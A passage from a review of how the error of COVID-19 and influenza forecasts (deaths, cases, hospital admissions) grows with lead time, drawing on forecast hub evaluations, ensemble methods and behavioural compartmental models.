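| Best model's score divided by the baseline's | 0.70 | 0.57 |
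| Number of models that beat the baseline | 11 | 19 |

A score of 35.8 is about as bad as a single-number forecast that misses by 36 deaths. The baseline's error nearly doubled from one week ahead to four, and the lowest score rose by 60%. Across all teams that forecast for the 50 states, error was about 76% higher at four weeks than at one.

Error and skill can both rise with lead time, as in this invented example. Suppose the true number of weekly deaths in a state rises by 10 each week, and irregular reporting typically shifts each weekly count up or down by 14. The baseline repeats the latest count. One week ahead, its error combines the missed rise of 10 with two reporting errors, one in the starting count and one in the outcome. If the reporting errors are independent, the typical total error is 22 deaths. Four weeks ahead, the missed rise is 40 and the typical total error is 45.

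A model that smooths out the reporting errors in past counts and predicts half of the rise would miss 5 deaths of the rise at one week and 20 at four. Reporting error in the count being forecast would bring its typical error to 15 deaths at one week and 24 at four. The model's error would grow by more than 60%, but the baseline's error would grow faster, so the model's error would fall from 67% of the baseline's to 55%.

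At one week, most of the error in the example comes from irregular reporting in the week of the outcome, which no model can predict. The trend, which a model can partly predict, causes more of the error at four weeks. The same reasoning may explain why the ensemble's advantage varied by place. Its relative WIS was 0.4 in New York, New Jersey and Indiana, but 0.9 in Vermont, Guam and the Virgin Islands, where weekly deaths were few and chance must have caused much of the variation.

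Irregular reporting also helps explain why the error grew so slowly. A constant mistake about the growth rate would make the error on the log scale four times as large at four weeks as at one, and if the growth rate drifted freely, the error would be eight times as large. The hub's error less than doubled over that span, although the comparison is loose because its scores are on raw counts. One-week forecasts probably already contained a large error unrelated to lead time.

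The lag between infection and death also makes short-range death forecasts easier, but it helps less at longer lead times. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, a model that calculated deaths from cases did worse at three and four weeks, when it relied more on forecast cases.

Skill and absolute error matter for different decisions. A health department choosing between the ensemble and the latest count had more reason to choose the ensemble four weeks ahead than one week ahead, because the baseline beat the ensemble in 3 of the weeks at the one-week lead and in none at the four-week lead. But to decide how much spare capacity to keep, the department needs to know the absolute error, which was much larger four weeks ahead.

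For most models, the coverage of the prediction intervals hardly changed between one and four weeks ahead, so the intervals must have widened roughly in step with the errors. Coverage should have fallen steeply if the models had ignored future changes in transmission. The intervals were already too narrow at one week.

### An evaluation that favoured the baseline

Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, scored the hub's four-week death forecasts for 2021 and concluded that most models did worse than the flat baseline. They compared 22 individual models, including the baseline, on the same 1,572 combinations of state and week. Using a common set is simpler than adjusting for missing forecasts, as relative WIS requires. But the disagreement with Cramer and colleagues probably has more to do with how they measured performance.

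Their measure of accuracy is the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, averaged over the year on a log scale. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in this average. They cancel almost completely for the baseline's flat forecast, because nearly every week's count serves once as a forecast and once as an outcome. If deaths ended the year at half their starting level, the baseline's average ratio would be about 0.95, close to the ideal of 1, however badly it had missed the waves in between.

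Colonna and colleagues also measured how widely the ratios varied. This spread is a better guide to the typical error because misses in opposite directions do not cancel. They describe the baseline as relatively imprecise on this measure, and it was not among the seven best models.

The baseline's intervals were its other advantage. Colonna and colleagues tested whether outcomes fell between each model's quantiles as often as they should, and multiplied the p-value from that test by a score for how narrow the intervals were. The p-values varied by several orders of magnitude and the narrowness scores by a factor of about three at most, so an overconfident model had almost no chance of ranking well. Only 6 of the 22 models had a median p-value above 0.05. The baseline ranked third on the combined score.

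The test assumes that the weekly outcomes are independent, but successive four-week forecasts cover mostly the same weeks, so it probably rejects too many models. Still, both evaluations found that overconfidence was common. They differ mainly in how heavily they penalise it, and the WIS penalises it lightly. The results of Cramer and colleagues are more useful to a department that wants the best central forecast, while the stricter test is relevant to one that plans for the upper end of an interval.

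Both evaluations found that the hub's ensemble did well, but the stricter test rejected it in 12 of 49 states, when chance alone should produce two or three rejections. Colonna and colleagues built another ensemble, weighted by past performance, that the test did not reject in any state. But they calculated its weights from the same outcomes they used to test it, so it would probably have done worse in real time.

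### From eight weeks to twenty

Few teams regularly forecast more than four weeks ahead. Cramer and colleagues found that these longer forecasts were less accurate on average. They found no clear overall difference between 8-week and 20-week forecasts, although the 8-week forecasts had slightly lower errors in early summer 2020, late spring 2021 and autumn 2021.

Only two teams made 20-week forecasts for all 50 states. Their average WIS was 2.9 to 4 times as high at 20 weeks as at one, according to the results section of the published paper. The abstract gives a range of three to five times, but Cramer and colleagues had already given that range in an earlier version, with data only up to April 2021, and may not have updated it when they added the later months. The figures in the results section are therefore safer to use.

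Either range is weak evidence about epidemic forecasting in general. The death counts used for scoring ran until about the end of October 2021, so only 20-week forecasts made by about mid-June could be scored. That leaves roughly 60 weeks of forecasts, or three non-overlapping 20-week periods. The ratio also compares each team only with itself, so a team with poor one-week forecasts would have a low ratio. It does not show whether either team beat a flat forecast at 20 weeks.

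*A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models* scored the hub's forecasts of cumulative deaths up to 21 weeks ahead, using data to January 2021. Accuracy again fell substantially for long-range forecasts. This result adds little independent evidence because the data came from the same hub and an overlapping period.

Errors at 8 and 20 weeks did not differ clearly, which fits the expectation that errors eventually level off. They may level off because they are already as large as they can plausibly get. Eight-week forecasts may have contained so little information about the timing of the next wave that looking another twelve weeks ahead made little difference.

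Cramer and colleagues split the WIS into three parts: the width of the intervals, the penalty for predicting too few deaths, and the penalty for predicting too many. All three increased between one and 20 weeks ahead, but the penalty for predicting too few deaths increased most. The coverage of the 95% intervals stayed about the same or fell. Cramer and colleagues conclude that the models did not allow enough for new surges at long lead times.

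Scoring raw counts penalises a missed rise more than a missed fall of the same proportion, which explains part of this imbalance. The conclusion about surges is still reasonable, because wider upper intervals would reduce the penalties for missed rises.

The description of the method mislabels a penalty in its worked example. The 50% interval runs from 40 to 60 and the outcome is 30, so the forecast was too high, but the text calls the penalty one for underprediction. If the analysis contained the same error, the long-range forecasts would have erred mainly by being too high. This seems unlikely, because Cramer and colleagues explicitly interpret the result as missed increases.

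### Errors on the rise and on the fall

Averages over 79 weeks don't show when forecasts failed, so Cramer and colleagues looked separately at states in four waves: the South and Southwest in summer 2020, the upper Midwest in late autumn 2020, Michigan during the Alpha wave in spring 2021, and most of the country during the Delta wave in summer 2021. In general, the models forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. This bias was stronger four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

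The ensemble had the same bias. Its intervals were wide enough to compensate for it in Louisiana and Michigan, but in North Dakota and Florida the 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes during the waves.

A forecaster who expects every trend to weaken will predict too few deaths during a steady rise and too many during a steady fall. Suppose deaths rise from 100 to 200 over four weeks and the forecaster predicts half of the rise. The forecast is 150, which is 50 too low. If deaths then fall back to 100 and the forecaster again predicts half of the change, the forecast is 150, which is 50 too high. Expecting trends to weaken is often sensible, because most waves end within a few months, but it produces large errors in the steepest waves.

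Not every compartmental model errs in this direction. The forecasts for Austin's hospitals, for example, were too high during surges.

The ensemble's four-week forecasts had their highest average WIS, 111.7, in the week ending 5 December 2020. That is far worse than the baseline's average of 70.1 over the whole period. Teams made those forecasts in early November, while the winter wave was growing. Of the 26 other models that forecast the same places that week, 15 did better than the ensemble. Taking a median removes the errors of a few unusual models, but it can't correct the forecast when most models miss in the same direction.

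The ensemble's worst one-week forecasts were for the second week of January 2021, with an average WIS of 72.7. Nine of the 26 other models did better. Deaths were very high at the time, which raises any score calculated from raw counts, and reporting delays over the holidays may have added to the errors.

### Why scoring only turning points misleads

Health departments most need a forecast when the trend is about to change. But Cramer and colleagues warn that judging models only by those weeks can reward a model that regularly predicts dramatic changes, including when none occur. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

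Suppose weekly deaths stand at 100 on each of 50 forecast dates. Four weeks later they are still 100 in 45 cases and have doubled to 200 in the other 5, and nothing in the earlier data distinguishes the two groups. One forecaster always predicts 100 and another always predicts 200. If an evaluator scores only the five surges, the second forecaster is right every time and the first is always 100 deaths too low. Over all 50 forecasts, the average error is 10 deaths for the first forecaster and 90 for the second.

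Scoring only the forecasts that preceded surges also makes accurate probabilities look wrong. Surges followed 5 of the 50 forecasts, so a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of a surge every time had the frequency exactly right. But in those five cases alone, the same forecaster seems to have badly underestimated the danger.

Evaluators can avoid rewarding forecasters who always predict a surge by sorting forecasts according to what was known at the time. Sudhakar and colleagues did this for Austin, using the change over the previous 14 days to separate periods of rising and falling numbers. Some rises continued and others stopped, so a forecaster who predicted a surge every time would have been wrong in some of the rising periods.

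Cramer and colleagues instead chose states whose waves were unusually severe or came earlier than elsewhere, which nobody could have known in advance. Some of the underprediction as deaths rose therefore results from how they selected the waves. They report that the four examples seemed representative of a larger set, but that set also consisted of waves. Over the full 79 weeks, the models generally incurred larger penalties for forecasts that were too low than for forecasts that were too high, which is stronger evidence of underprediction.

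Cramer and colleagues consider it difficult to adapt a proper score to reward good forecasts both at turning points and in ordinary weeks. A department that wants early warnings can at least count a model's false alarms along with the surges it predicted. In the example, the second forecaster predicted all five surges but also raised 45 false alarms.

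## Forecasts of cases and hospital admissions, one to four weeks ahead

Cramer and colleagues found that death forecasts in the US hub remained more accurate than the flat baseline at least four weeks ahead, and that the ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline overall. Health departments would often rather have good case forecasts, because cases rise weeks before deaths and leave more time to act. But the hub's case forecasts were far less reliable than its death forecasts.

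### Cases in the United States

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, scored 9.7 million case forecasts from late July 2020 to December 2021, about 9.4 million of them for individual counties. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the flat baseline for states and territories, and 11 did for the whole country. About two-thirds of models had beaten it when forecasting deaths. Lopez and colleagues write in their abstract that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, but this does not match their own counts or their discussion, where they write that few did.

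The intervals were much too narrow. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale, and the worst 95% intervals contained only 23%. One model, LNQ-ens1, had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes for counties, states and the country. Its team combined three machine-learning models and chose their weights by hand each week. But the team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so the model's coverage is hard to compare with that of teams that forecast those waves.

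Coverage was worst when a wave was starting. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the hub ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes in states and territories, even one week ahead. Coverage fell sharply again in later surges, and in December 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing the case forecasts. In the last set it published, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every lead time. Judged by coverage, the forecasts were usable less than a week ahead at the start of a wave, although the ensemble beat the baseline on average over the whole period.

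Lopez and colleagues also sorted the weeks by whether cases were rising, peaking, falling or at a low point. Most teams did worst while cases were rising and next worst while they were falling. The baseline, which always predicts no change, did better than most teams in both phases because its intervals were wider. Sorting weeks by what happened in them favours wide intervals, so this comparison probably makes the teams look somewhat worse than they were. But about two-thirds of the teams also did worse than the baseline across all weeks.

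Lopez and colleagues found little change when they repeated the analysis without the weeks whose counts health authorities later revised, and again without the 3% of weeks that contained suspicious jumps, so faulty data do not seem to explain the poor results. They put more weight on the lack of an early signal, because no routine surveillance data reliably change before case numbers do. In earlier research, internet searches, insurance claims and online surveys had improved case forecasts only modestly, and wastewater data gave mixed results. Only 3 of the 26 models assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period.

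### Cases and deaths across Europe

The European hub allows a more direct comparison of cases and deaths, because it combined forecasts of both in the same way, for the same 32 countries and the same year (March 2021 to March 2022). Sherratt and colleagues report that the ensemble's median relative WIS worsened from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four weeks for cases, but only from 0.69 to 0.76 for deaths. At one week, the ensemble improved on the baseline more for cases than for deaths, but by four weeks its advantage on cases had shrunk from 38% to 10%.

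In a table in the same paper, the case ensemble keeps much more of its advantage. Sherratt and colleagues do not explain the gap, but two differences in method probably account for it. First, the figures above describe the ensemble that the hub published each week, which took the mean of the teams' forecasts until 26 July 2021 and the median from then on. For the table, Sherratt and colleagues rebuilt the ensemble afterwards with a single method for the whole year. Second, the figures above are medians across countries, while the table gives score ratios averaged over all targets.

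| Ensemble (score relative to the baseline) | Cases, 1 week | Cases, 4 weeks | Deaths, 1 week | Deaths, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published, median across countries | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Rebuilt with medians, average ratio | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Rebuilt with means, average ratio | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.84 |

A rough calculation supports this explanation for cases. The hub used means for 20 of the 52 weeks, and weighting the two rebuilt ensembles accordingly gives a ratio of 0.91 for cases at four weeks, close to the published 0.90. For deaths at one week, it gives 1.07, well above the published 0.69. A few absurd forecasts can push an average ratio above 1 but hardly move a median across 32 countries, so how the scores were summarised probably matters more for deaths.

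Part of the decline in skill from 0.62 to 0.90 therefore seems to come from how the hub combined the forecasts. When they are combined by median all year, the ensemble's advantage on cases shrinks from 36% at one week to 22% at four, while on deaths it stays at 38% or 39%. Case forecasts still lose skill faster than death forecasts, but the difference is smaller than in the published figures.

The case ensemble's prediction intervals contained about the right share of observed values at one week but increasingly too few after that, while the death ensemble's 95% intervals had about the right coverage at all four lead times. Sherratt and colleagues advise relying more on death forecasts than on case forecasts beyond two weeks. They point out that one COVID-19 infection typically leads to the next in less than a week, so a longer case forecast is valid only if both transmission and testing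 stay stable over several rounds of infection.

These results are for an ensemble, and a health department using one team's model would usually have done worse. The median score of the individual models, over both quantities and all lead times, was 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline. Sherratt and colleagues also left out forecasts made around the time of any count that was later corrected by more than 5%. This is reasonable for judging the models, but people using the forecasts at the time didn't know which counts would change.

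### Two preregistered rounds in Germany and Poland

The organisers of the German and Polish hub registered their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, so they could not choose a flattering period or measure later. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, cover ten weeks of the second wave, from October to December 2020. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022), in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, cover twelve weekly rounds of forecasts from January to March 2021. Dividing the median ensemble's WIS by the flat baseline's gives these ratios:

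| | 1 week | 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| German cases, autumn 2020 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Polish cases, autumn 2020 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| German cases, early 2021 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Polish cases, early 2021 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| German deaths, autumn 2020 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Polish deaths, autumn 2020 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| German deaths, early 2021 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Polish deaths, early 2021 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The ensemble's case forecasts lost skill between one and two weeks ahead in both countries and both rounds. Its death forecasts gained skill in three of the four comparisons and stayed level in the other. Each ratio is based on only 9 to 12 forecasts, but the pattern is consistent.

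The actual lead times were shorter than their labels. Teams used data up to Monday to forecast weeks that ended on Saturday, so a "one-week" forecast reached five days ahead and a "two-week" forecast twelve. Teams already had the counts for the first week's Sunday and Monday.

Over the two rounds together, the median ensemble's case forecasts at three and four weeks were no better than a flat baseline, which assumes no change. Its four-week 95% intervals for cases contained 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany (68%) and 10 of 19 in Poland (53%). For deaths, the ensemble's coverage was close to the stated level even at four weeks.

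Much of the poor performance came in November 2020, when most models predicted that the rapid growth in German cases would continue just as it stopped. A partial lockdown had begun on 2 November, and stricter criteria for testing followed on 11 November. German cases stayed on a plateau for about half of the autumn round, so the baseline, which predicted no change, was unusually hard to beat. The ensemble's central two-week forecasts missed by an average of 37,620 cases a week, compared with 32,690 for the baseline.

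Changes in testing and reporting also distorted the case counts, so a model could have predicted the epidemic exactly and still missed them. In early September 2020, Poland began requiring people to have four symptoms at once to get a test, and in late October it lowered this to one. On 24 November it added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to its record.

A second simple rule extends the latest weekly growth rate if the last three counts all rose or all fell, and otherwise predicts a plateau. In early 2021, when trends lasted a long time, the ensemble's two-week score for German cases was only 13% better than this rule's. For German deaths, its score was less than half the rule's (225 against 490, where lower is better). Case forecasters were mostly extrapolating a trend, as the rule does, whereas death forecasters could use recent case counts.

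Some teams forecast cases better by using information beyond case counts. Polish cases peaked around Easter 2021, a week after the government tightened its restrictions on 27 March. Two teams based in Poland had expected the tightening and forecast the downturn, while the ensemble predicted further growth. One of those teams scored 30% better than the ensemble at two weeks over the whole round. Such knowledge helped more at longer lead times, and at one week the ensemble did slightly better than that team.

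The Alpha variant, which turned falling German cases into a new rise in late February 2021, was harder to allow for. People had discussed this possibility for weeks, but Germany had little representative sequencing data, and only two teams forecasting for Germany built the variant into their models, both from 1 March. Within a week, one of these models, Karlen-pypm, went from the most optimistic forecast of any model to the most pessimistic. Its equations could produce either forecast, depending on what its author assumed about the variant.

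Forecasts were also less skilful for smaller places. In early 2021, the ensemble's one-week score for German cases was 41% better than the baseline's nationally but only 11% better for states. In Poland, the figures were 55% nationally and 40% for provinces. Fewer teams made regional forecasts, which explains some of the gap, but Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern among US states and counties. They attribute it to chance, which has a larger effect where cases are few. The pattern matters because hospitals and health departments mostly plan for their own area.

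### Human forecasters

If case forecasts depend so much on lockdowns, variants and testing rules, a person who reads the news might forecast them as well as a model. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* tested this with a web application in which volunteers drew forecasts and uncertainty ranges. The researchers averaged these into a crowd forecast, submitted it to the hub weekly for 21 weeks, and compared it with an ensemble of the other teams' models.

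The crowd's error was 11% lower than the ensemble's for cases two weeks ahead, and it was also lower at the other three lead times. For deaths two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was 26% higher. Neither the volunteers nor the models foresaw the turn in Germany in November 2020, but the volunteers adjusted fastest afterwards, possibly because they knew about the lockdown and the new testing rules. They seem to have been less good at estimating how many deaths would follow from a given number of cases, a calculation that suits a computer.

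The volunteers were overconfident. Their 90% intervals for cases contained 55% of outcomes at two weeks and 38% at four, and their 50% intervals at four weeks contained only 5%. They made their intervals only slightly wider for the fourth week than for the first, so a hospital that planned for the top of their range would have had little protection. They still scored best on the WIS because their central forecasts were good and the score penalises narrow intervals lightly.

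The crowd was also very small. A typical forecast combined six people's predictions, and the only two people who took part every week co-wrote the study. Adding the crowd forecast and one of the researchers' models to the ensemble reduced its two-week case error by 10%, so human judgement may be more useful as an addition to models than as a replacement for them.

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes a similar experiment, with less encouraging results about how well people judge uncertainty. Both the human forecasters and the hub's ensemble predicted far too many cases for three weeks after the July 2021 peak. Beyond one week ahead, every method's prediction intervals for cases were too narrow, and their coverage worsened with lead time.

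### Hospital admissions

Hospital admissions should be easier to forecast than cases and harder than deaths, because patients usually enter hospital after they could have tested positive and before any death. The lag between cases and admissions helps for only a short time. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, a study of English hospital trusts, included models that calculate admissions from cases. One of these, a time-series regression, needed case forecasts to predict admissions more than seven days ahead, and any error in the case forecasts carried over into the admission forecasts.

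In the 2021–22 season, the US influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, switched its target to weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that 6 of 22 models beat the flat baseline in the first season and 12 of 17 in the second, counting the ensemble each time. They also report the coverage of the 95% intervals at each lead time.

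| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, 2021–22 | 89% | 86% | 85% | 83% |
| Ensemble, 2022–23 | 86% | 82% | 79% | 78% |
| Flat baseline, 2021–22 | 82% | 84% | 82% | 82% |
| Flat baseline, 2022–23 | 79% | 74% | 71% | 70% |

The ensemble's coverage fell by 6 percentage points between one week and four in the first season and by 8 in the second. This is a much gentler decline than for COVID-19 cases in Germany and Poland, though the diseases and periods differ. (FluSight's lead times are also generous, since its "one-week" forecast was for the week already under way.)

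Coverage varied widely within a season, which the seasonal averages don't show. In 2022–23, influenza rose unusually early and steeply, reaching 26,600 admissions a week nationally in early December. During that wave, the ensemble's one-week intervals contained only 29% of outcomes in one week, and its four-week intervals contained only 15% in another. Yet in 61% of weeks that season, the four-week intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes. Since their average coverage for the season was 78%, coverage in the remaining weeks must have averaged roughly 43% to 59%. A hospital could have relied on the intervals for most of the winter, but they were close to useless when admissions were rising quickly.

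The ensemble has improved since then. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) scored its forecasts for states and territories over three seasons, combining results for the current week and the following three.

| Season | Ensemble's WIS relative to the baseline | Ensemble's 95% coverage | Baseline's 95% coverage |
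|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 0.73 | 81% | 68% |
| 2023–24 | 0.74 | 92% | 86% |
| 2024–25 | 0.60 | 91% | 78% |

The jump in coverage in 2023–24 may be due more to the season than to the models, because the baseline's coverage rose even more. By then, the baseline's data also included the steep changes of 2022, which widened its intervals. The 2024–25 result is more impressive because the ensemble's coverage stayed almost the same through several peaks and rapid changes, while the baseline's fell by 8 points. The ensemble's advantage in WIS also grew to 40%.

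Forecasts can improve overall without losing accuracy more slowly as lead time grows. Frutos and colleagues averaged over the lead times, so the gains they found could have come mainly from the nearest weeks or from the furthest. Mathis and colleagues split two seasons by lead time, and coverage fell slightly faster with lead time in the second. The same weakness remained in 2023–24. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, nine models, including the ensemble, had 95% intervals that contained more than 90% of outcomes, but coverage was lowest on 30 December 2023, when admissions peaked.

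Better early signals may have helped the forecasts. The *season summary 2025 presentation* by Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes an influenza model that predicts hospital admissions from recent admissions and emergency department visits. Adding those visits improved the model's score more than adding Google symptom searches or wastewater data did.

Admissions can be harder to forecast than cases. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) evaluated real-time forecasts up to 28 days ahead, using a score that the WIS approximates. Error increased with lead time for most targets, and averaged 0.25 for COVID-19 cases and 0.39 for COVID-19 hospitalisations. The hospitalisation error jumped at 3, 10, 17 and 24 days. Because these jumps are a week apart, they probably come from how hospital counts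 vary over the week rather than from the spread of the virus.

### How many models an ensemble needs

The US hub received case forecasts from 67 teams, but a new hub, or one in a small country, may attract only a few. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) measured how much the number of models matters. They used the European hub's forecasts of cases and deaths for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France. They built ensembles from the possible combinations of two or more models that had forecast together for at least half of the year, and compared each with an ensemble of all available models. They used medians throughout so that the hub's change of method in July 2021 would not affect the result.

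Most of the improvement came from increasing the ensemble from two models to four. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more beat the flat baseline. Larger ensembles also differed less from one another, so it mattered less which teams took part. Becker and colleagues recommend taking the unweighted median of about four to six models. Their main results are for one and two weeks ahead, and they did not study hospital admissions.

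Averaging more models brings diminishing gains because the models share some of their errors. Suppose half of the variance in each model's error is common to all of them and the other half is independent. Averaging four models then reduces the typical error by 21%. Going from four to twelve reduces it by only another 7%, and the total reduction cannot exceed 29% however many models are added. One shared error was that most US teams predicted too few cases while cases were rising.

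Becker and colleagues found no consistent benefit from keeping only the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models that had performed best over the previous four weeks. Mixing different types of model made no clear difference either.

Frutos and colleagues found something similar for influenza admissions. In every season, at least one way of weighting models by recent performance beat the plain median, but it was not reliably the same one. For national forecasts, a weighted mean based on the previous two weeks had 20% less error than the plain median in 2024–25, but more than twice its error in 2022–23. A weighted median based on six weeks had 9% less error than the plain median in 2023–24 and 8% more in 2024–25. Choosing the previous season's best method would therefore have been risky, and they suggest using the plain median until another method is shown to be reliably better.

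The advice to collect four to six models depends on having a reasonable mix of teams. Becker and colleagues note that their pool contained no near-identical models and none that was clearly poor throughout. Six versions of the same SEIR model, fitted to the same data, would share much more than half of their error, so a hub would gain much less from combining them.

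## Whether compartmental structure improves forecasts, and at which lead times

Compartmental models were among both the best and the worst forecasters of deaths in the US hub, so compartmental structure does not guarantee a good forecast. It might still help on average, or only at some lead times. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* gives reasons for and against expecting a benefit. A mechanistic model can predict a course unlike any in past data, while a statistical model usually predicts trends like those already in its data. But every compartmental model simplifies the disease, and a wrong assumption may harm a model with many parameters more than it harms a flexible statistical one. Statistical models may also make better use of a long record of past epidemics, which a new disease lacks.

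### Model types among the US death forecasts

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, compared 490,210 death forecasts that 61 models in the US hub made between April 2020 and March 2021. The forecasts covered 57 places and lead times of one to 20 weeks. They divided the error of each central forecast by the place's population. They then compared types of model with a flat forecast for the same place, date and lead time, so that teams gained no advantage by forecasting only easy weeks.

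Statistical models and ensembles were more accurate than ordinary compartmental models up to about four weeks ahead, but less accurate beyond four to five weeks. Compartmental models with state resetting did best on average at both short and long lead times. In state resetting, modellers adjust the numbers in the compartments to recent data just before forecasting.

Rahmandad and colleagues suggest that a flexible statistical model can fit the past closely and extrapolate well for a few weeks, but that many long-range paths are consistent with the same past. A compartmental model's equations rule out most of those paths. In the simulated outbreaks of Béchade and colleagues, mechanistic models already did better relative to statistical ones at 14 days ahead than at 7, which fits this explanation.

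The reversal is weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. About half of the models stopped at four weeks, so the set of teams changed at the same lead time as the ranking. If the statistical teams that forecast further ahead were worse than those that stopped, the ranking could reverse even if compartmental structure gave no advantage. Only about 9% of the models, five or six in all, reset their states, and Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge that resetting may simply be a sign of a more sophisticated team. Accuracy also varied widely within each type of model.

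### How fast the error grew

Error grew by about 8% on average for each added week of lead time. If this growth compounds, error is 26% higher at four weeks than at one, far less than the 76% that Cramer and colleagues found in the same hub.

Part of the gap probably arises because the 8% is an average over as many as 20 weeks, and errors tend to level off. An error that grew by 21% a week from week one to week four and by 6% a week after that would rise by 76% by week four, yet its growth through week 20 would still average about 8% a week. Growth of 8% a week for 19 weeks makes an error 4.3 times as large, close to the 2.9 to 4 times that Cramer and colleagues report for the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead. The results of the two analyses are therefore much closer at long lead times than at short ones.

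The measures also differ. Cramer and colleagues averaged the WIS in deaths, so populous states dominated their result, while dividing by population gives Vermont as much weight as Texas. In a small state, chance causes much of the error even one week ahead, so the error grows proportionally less with lead time. The WIS also depends on the prediction intervals, which Rahmandad and colleagues deliberately left out of their main comparison. If the better teams were more likely to keep forecasting at long lead times, the average error would grow more slowly than any single team's error. The 21% a week figure is safer for comparing next week's forecast with next month's.

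### What state resetting corrects

A compartmental model that runs from the start of an epidemic gradually drifts from the data. Suppose that by the forecast date it has 2,000 infectious people, when recent cases and deaths imply 3,000. Even if its growth rate is correct, its forecasts will be a third too low at every lead time. Resetting the model to match the recent data raises the number to 3,000 before the forecast begins.

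This correction matters most at short lead times because the other errors are still small. In the earlier SEIR example, an error of 0.1 in R made the forecast 8% too high after one week and 84% too high after eight. An error of a third in the starting numbers is much larger than the one-week error but much smaller than the eight-week error.

Some teams reset the model by a rule of thumb, and others use a Kalman filter, which weighs the model's numbers against each new observation according to their uncertainty. *Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City* (2025) describes a model that updates its compartments and parameters this way every week, then holds mobility, indoor contacts and reporting rates fixed during the forecast. A filter therefore improves the starting point but does not predict how transmission will change.

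### SEIRb and the pull towards R = 1

To test which features helped, Rahmandad and colleagues built a deliberately simple model called SEIRb, where the b stands for behaviour. It has the four SEIR compartments, resets E and I once before each forecast, and calculates the transmission rate from the deaths that people have recently seen:

β = β0 × w / (1 + αf)^k

Here β0 is the transmission rate when nobody is worried, w is the effect of the weather, and f is the perceived risk of death, which follows the daily death rate per head with a delay. The delay can be shorter when deaths rise than when they fall, since people may take precautions faster than they give them up. The parameters α and k set how strongly people and governments react. (The paper writes γ for k, but γ is the recovery rate elsewhere in these equations.)

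Suppose R would be 2.5 if nobody reacted, k is 1, and α is 0.3 when f is in deaths per million people per day. Infections rise when f is 2, because R is 2.5/1.6, or about 1.6, and fall when f is 10, because R is 2.5/4, or about 0.6. R is 1 when f is 5, so deaths tend to return to about 5 per million per day. They usually overshoot that level, producing waves, because deaths come weeks after infections and people react later still.

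The flat baseline benefits from this feedback without modelling it. When R is 1, infections stay level and, after a delay, deaths do too, as the baseline predicts. Extrapolating this month's growth for two more months assumes that nobody will react. Rahmandad and colleagues offer this as the reason a flat forecast beat many of the hub's models.

Because of this feedback, forecasters may also be able to estimate the level around which deaths will fluctuate months ahead, even if they cannot predict when the next wave will peak. In the example, the level at which R equals 1 falls from 5 deaths per million to 2.5 if 30% of people become immune, and rises from 5 to 6.7 if winter weather raises transmission by 20%.

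Rahmandad and colleagues fitted SEIRb separately to 53 states and territories on 46 weekly dates and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead from each. They then repeated this with one feature removed at a time:

| Feature removed | Effect on the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Behavioural response | Clearly worse than the median of all the models, and worse than most individual hub models |
| State resetting | Notably worse at short lead times, but not beyond eight weeks |
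| Weather | Worse, mainly at longer lead times |

The full model did better than the median of the hub's models and the SEIRb versions combined. Among individual models, it ranked in the top ten at short lead times and second beyond five weeks.

Without its behavioural response, SEIRb is an SEIR model with a weather effect and well-chosen starting numbers, and it forecast poorly. Most of SEIRb's advantage therefore comes from that response, which is its rule for future transmission. Some of the hub's better compartmental models had rules with a similar effect. In the "most likely" scenario of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's model, restrictions switched on or off when projected deaths crossed 8 per million per day, and in other models, R drifted back towards 1.

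### The claim of information at 20 weeks

Rahmandad and colleagues report that SEIRb remained more informative than the flat forecast at lead times up to 20 weeks. They present this as an answer to the argument by Castro and colleagues that the course of an epidemic cannot be forecast precisely. The two claims are compatible, because SEIRb can have smaller errors than a flat forecast without being able to predict a peak from the rise before it, which Castro and colleagues doubted anyone could do.

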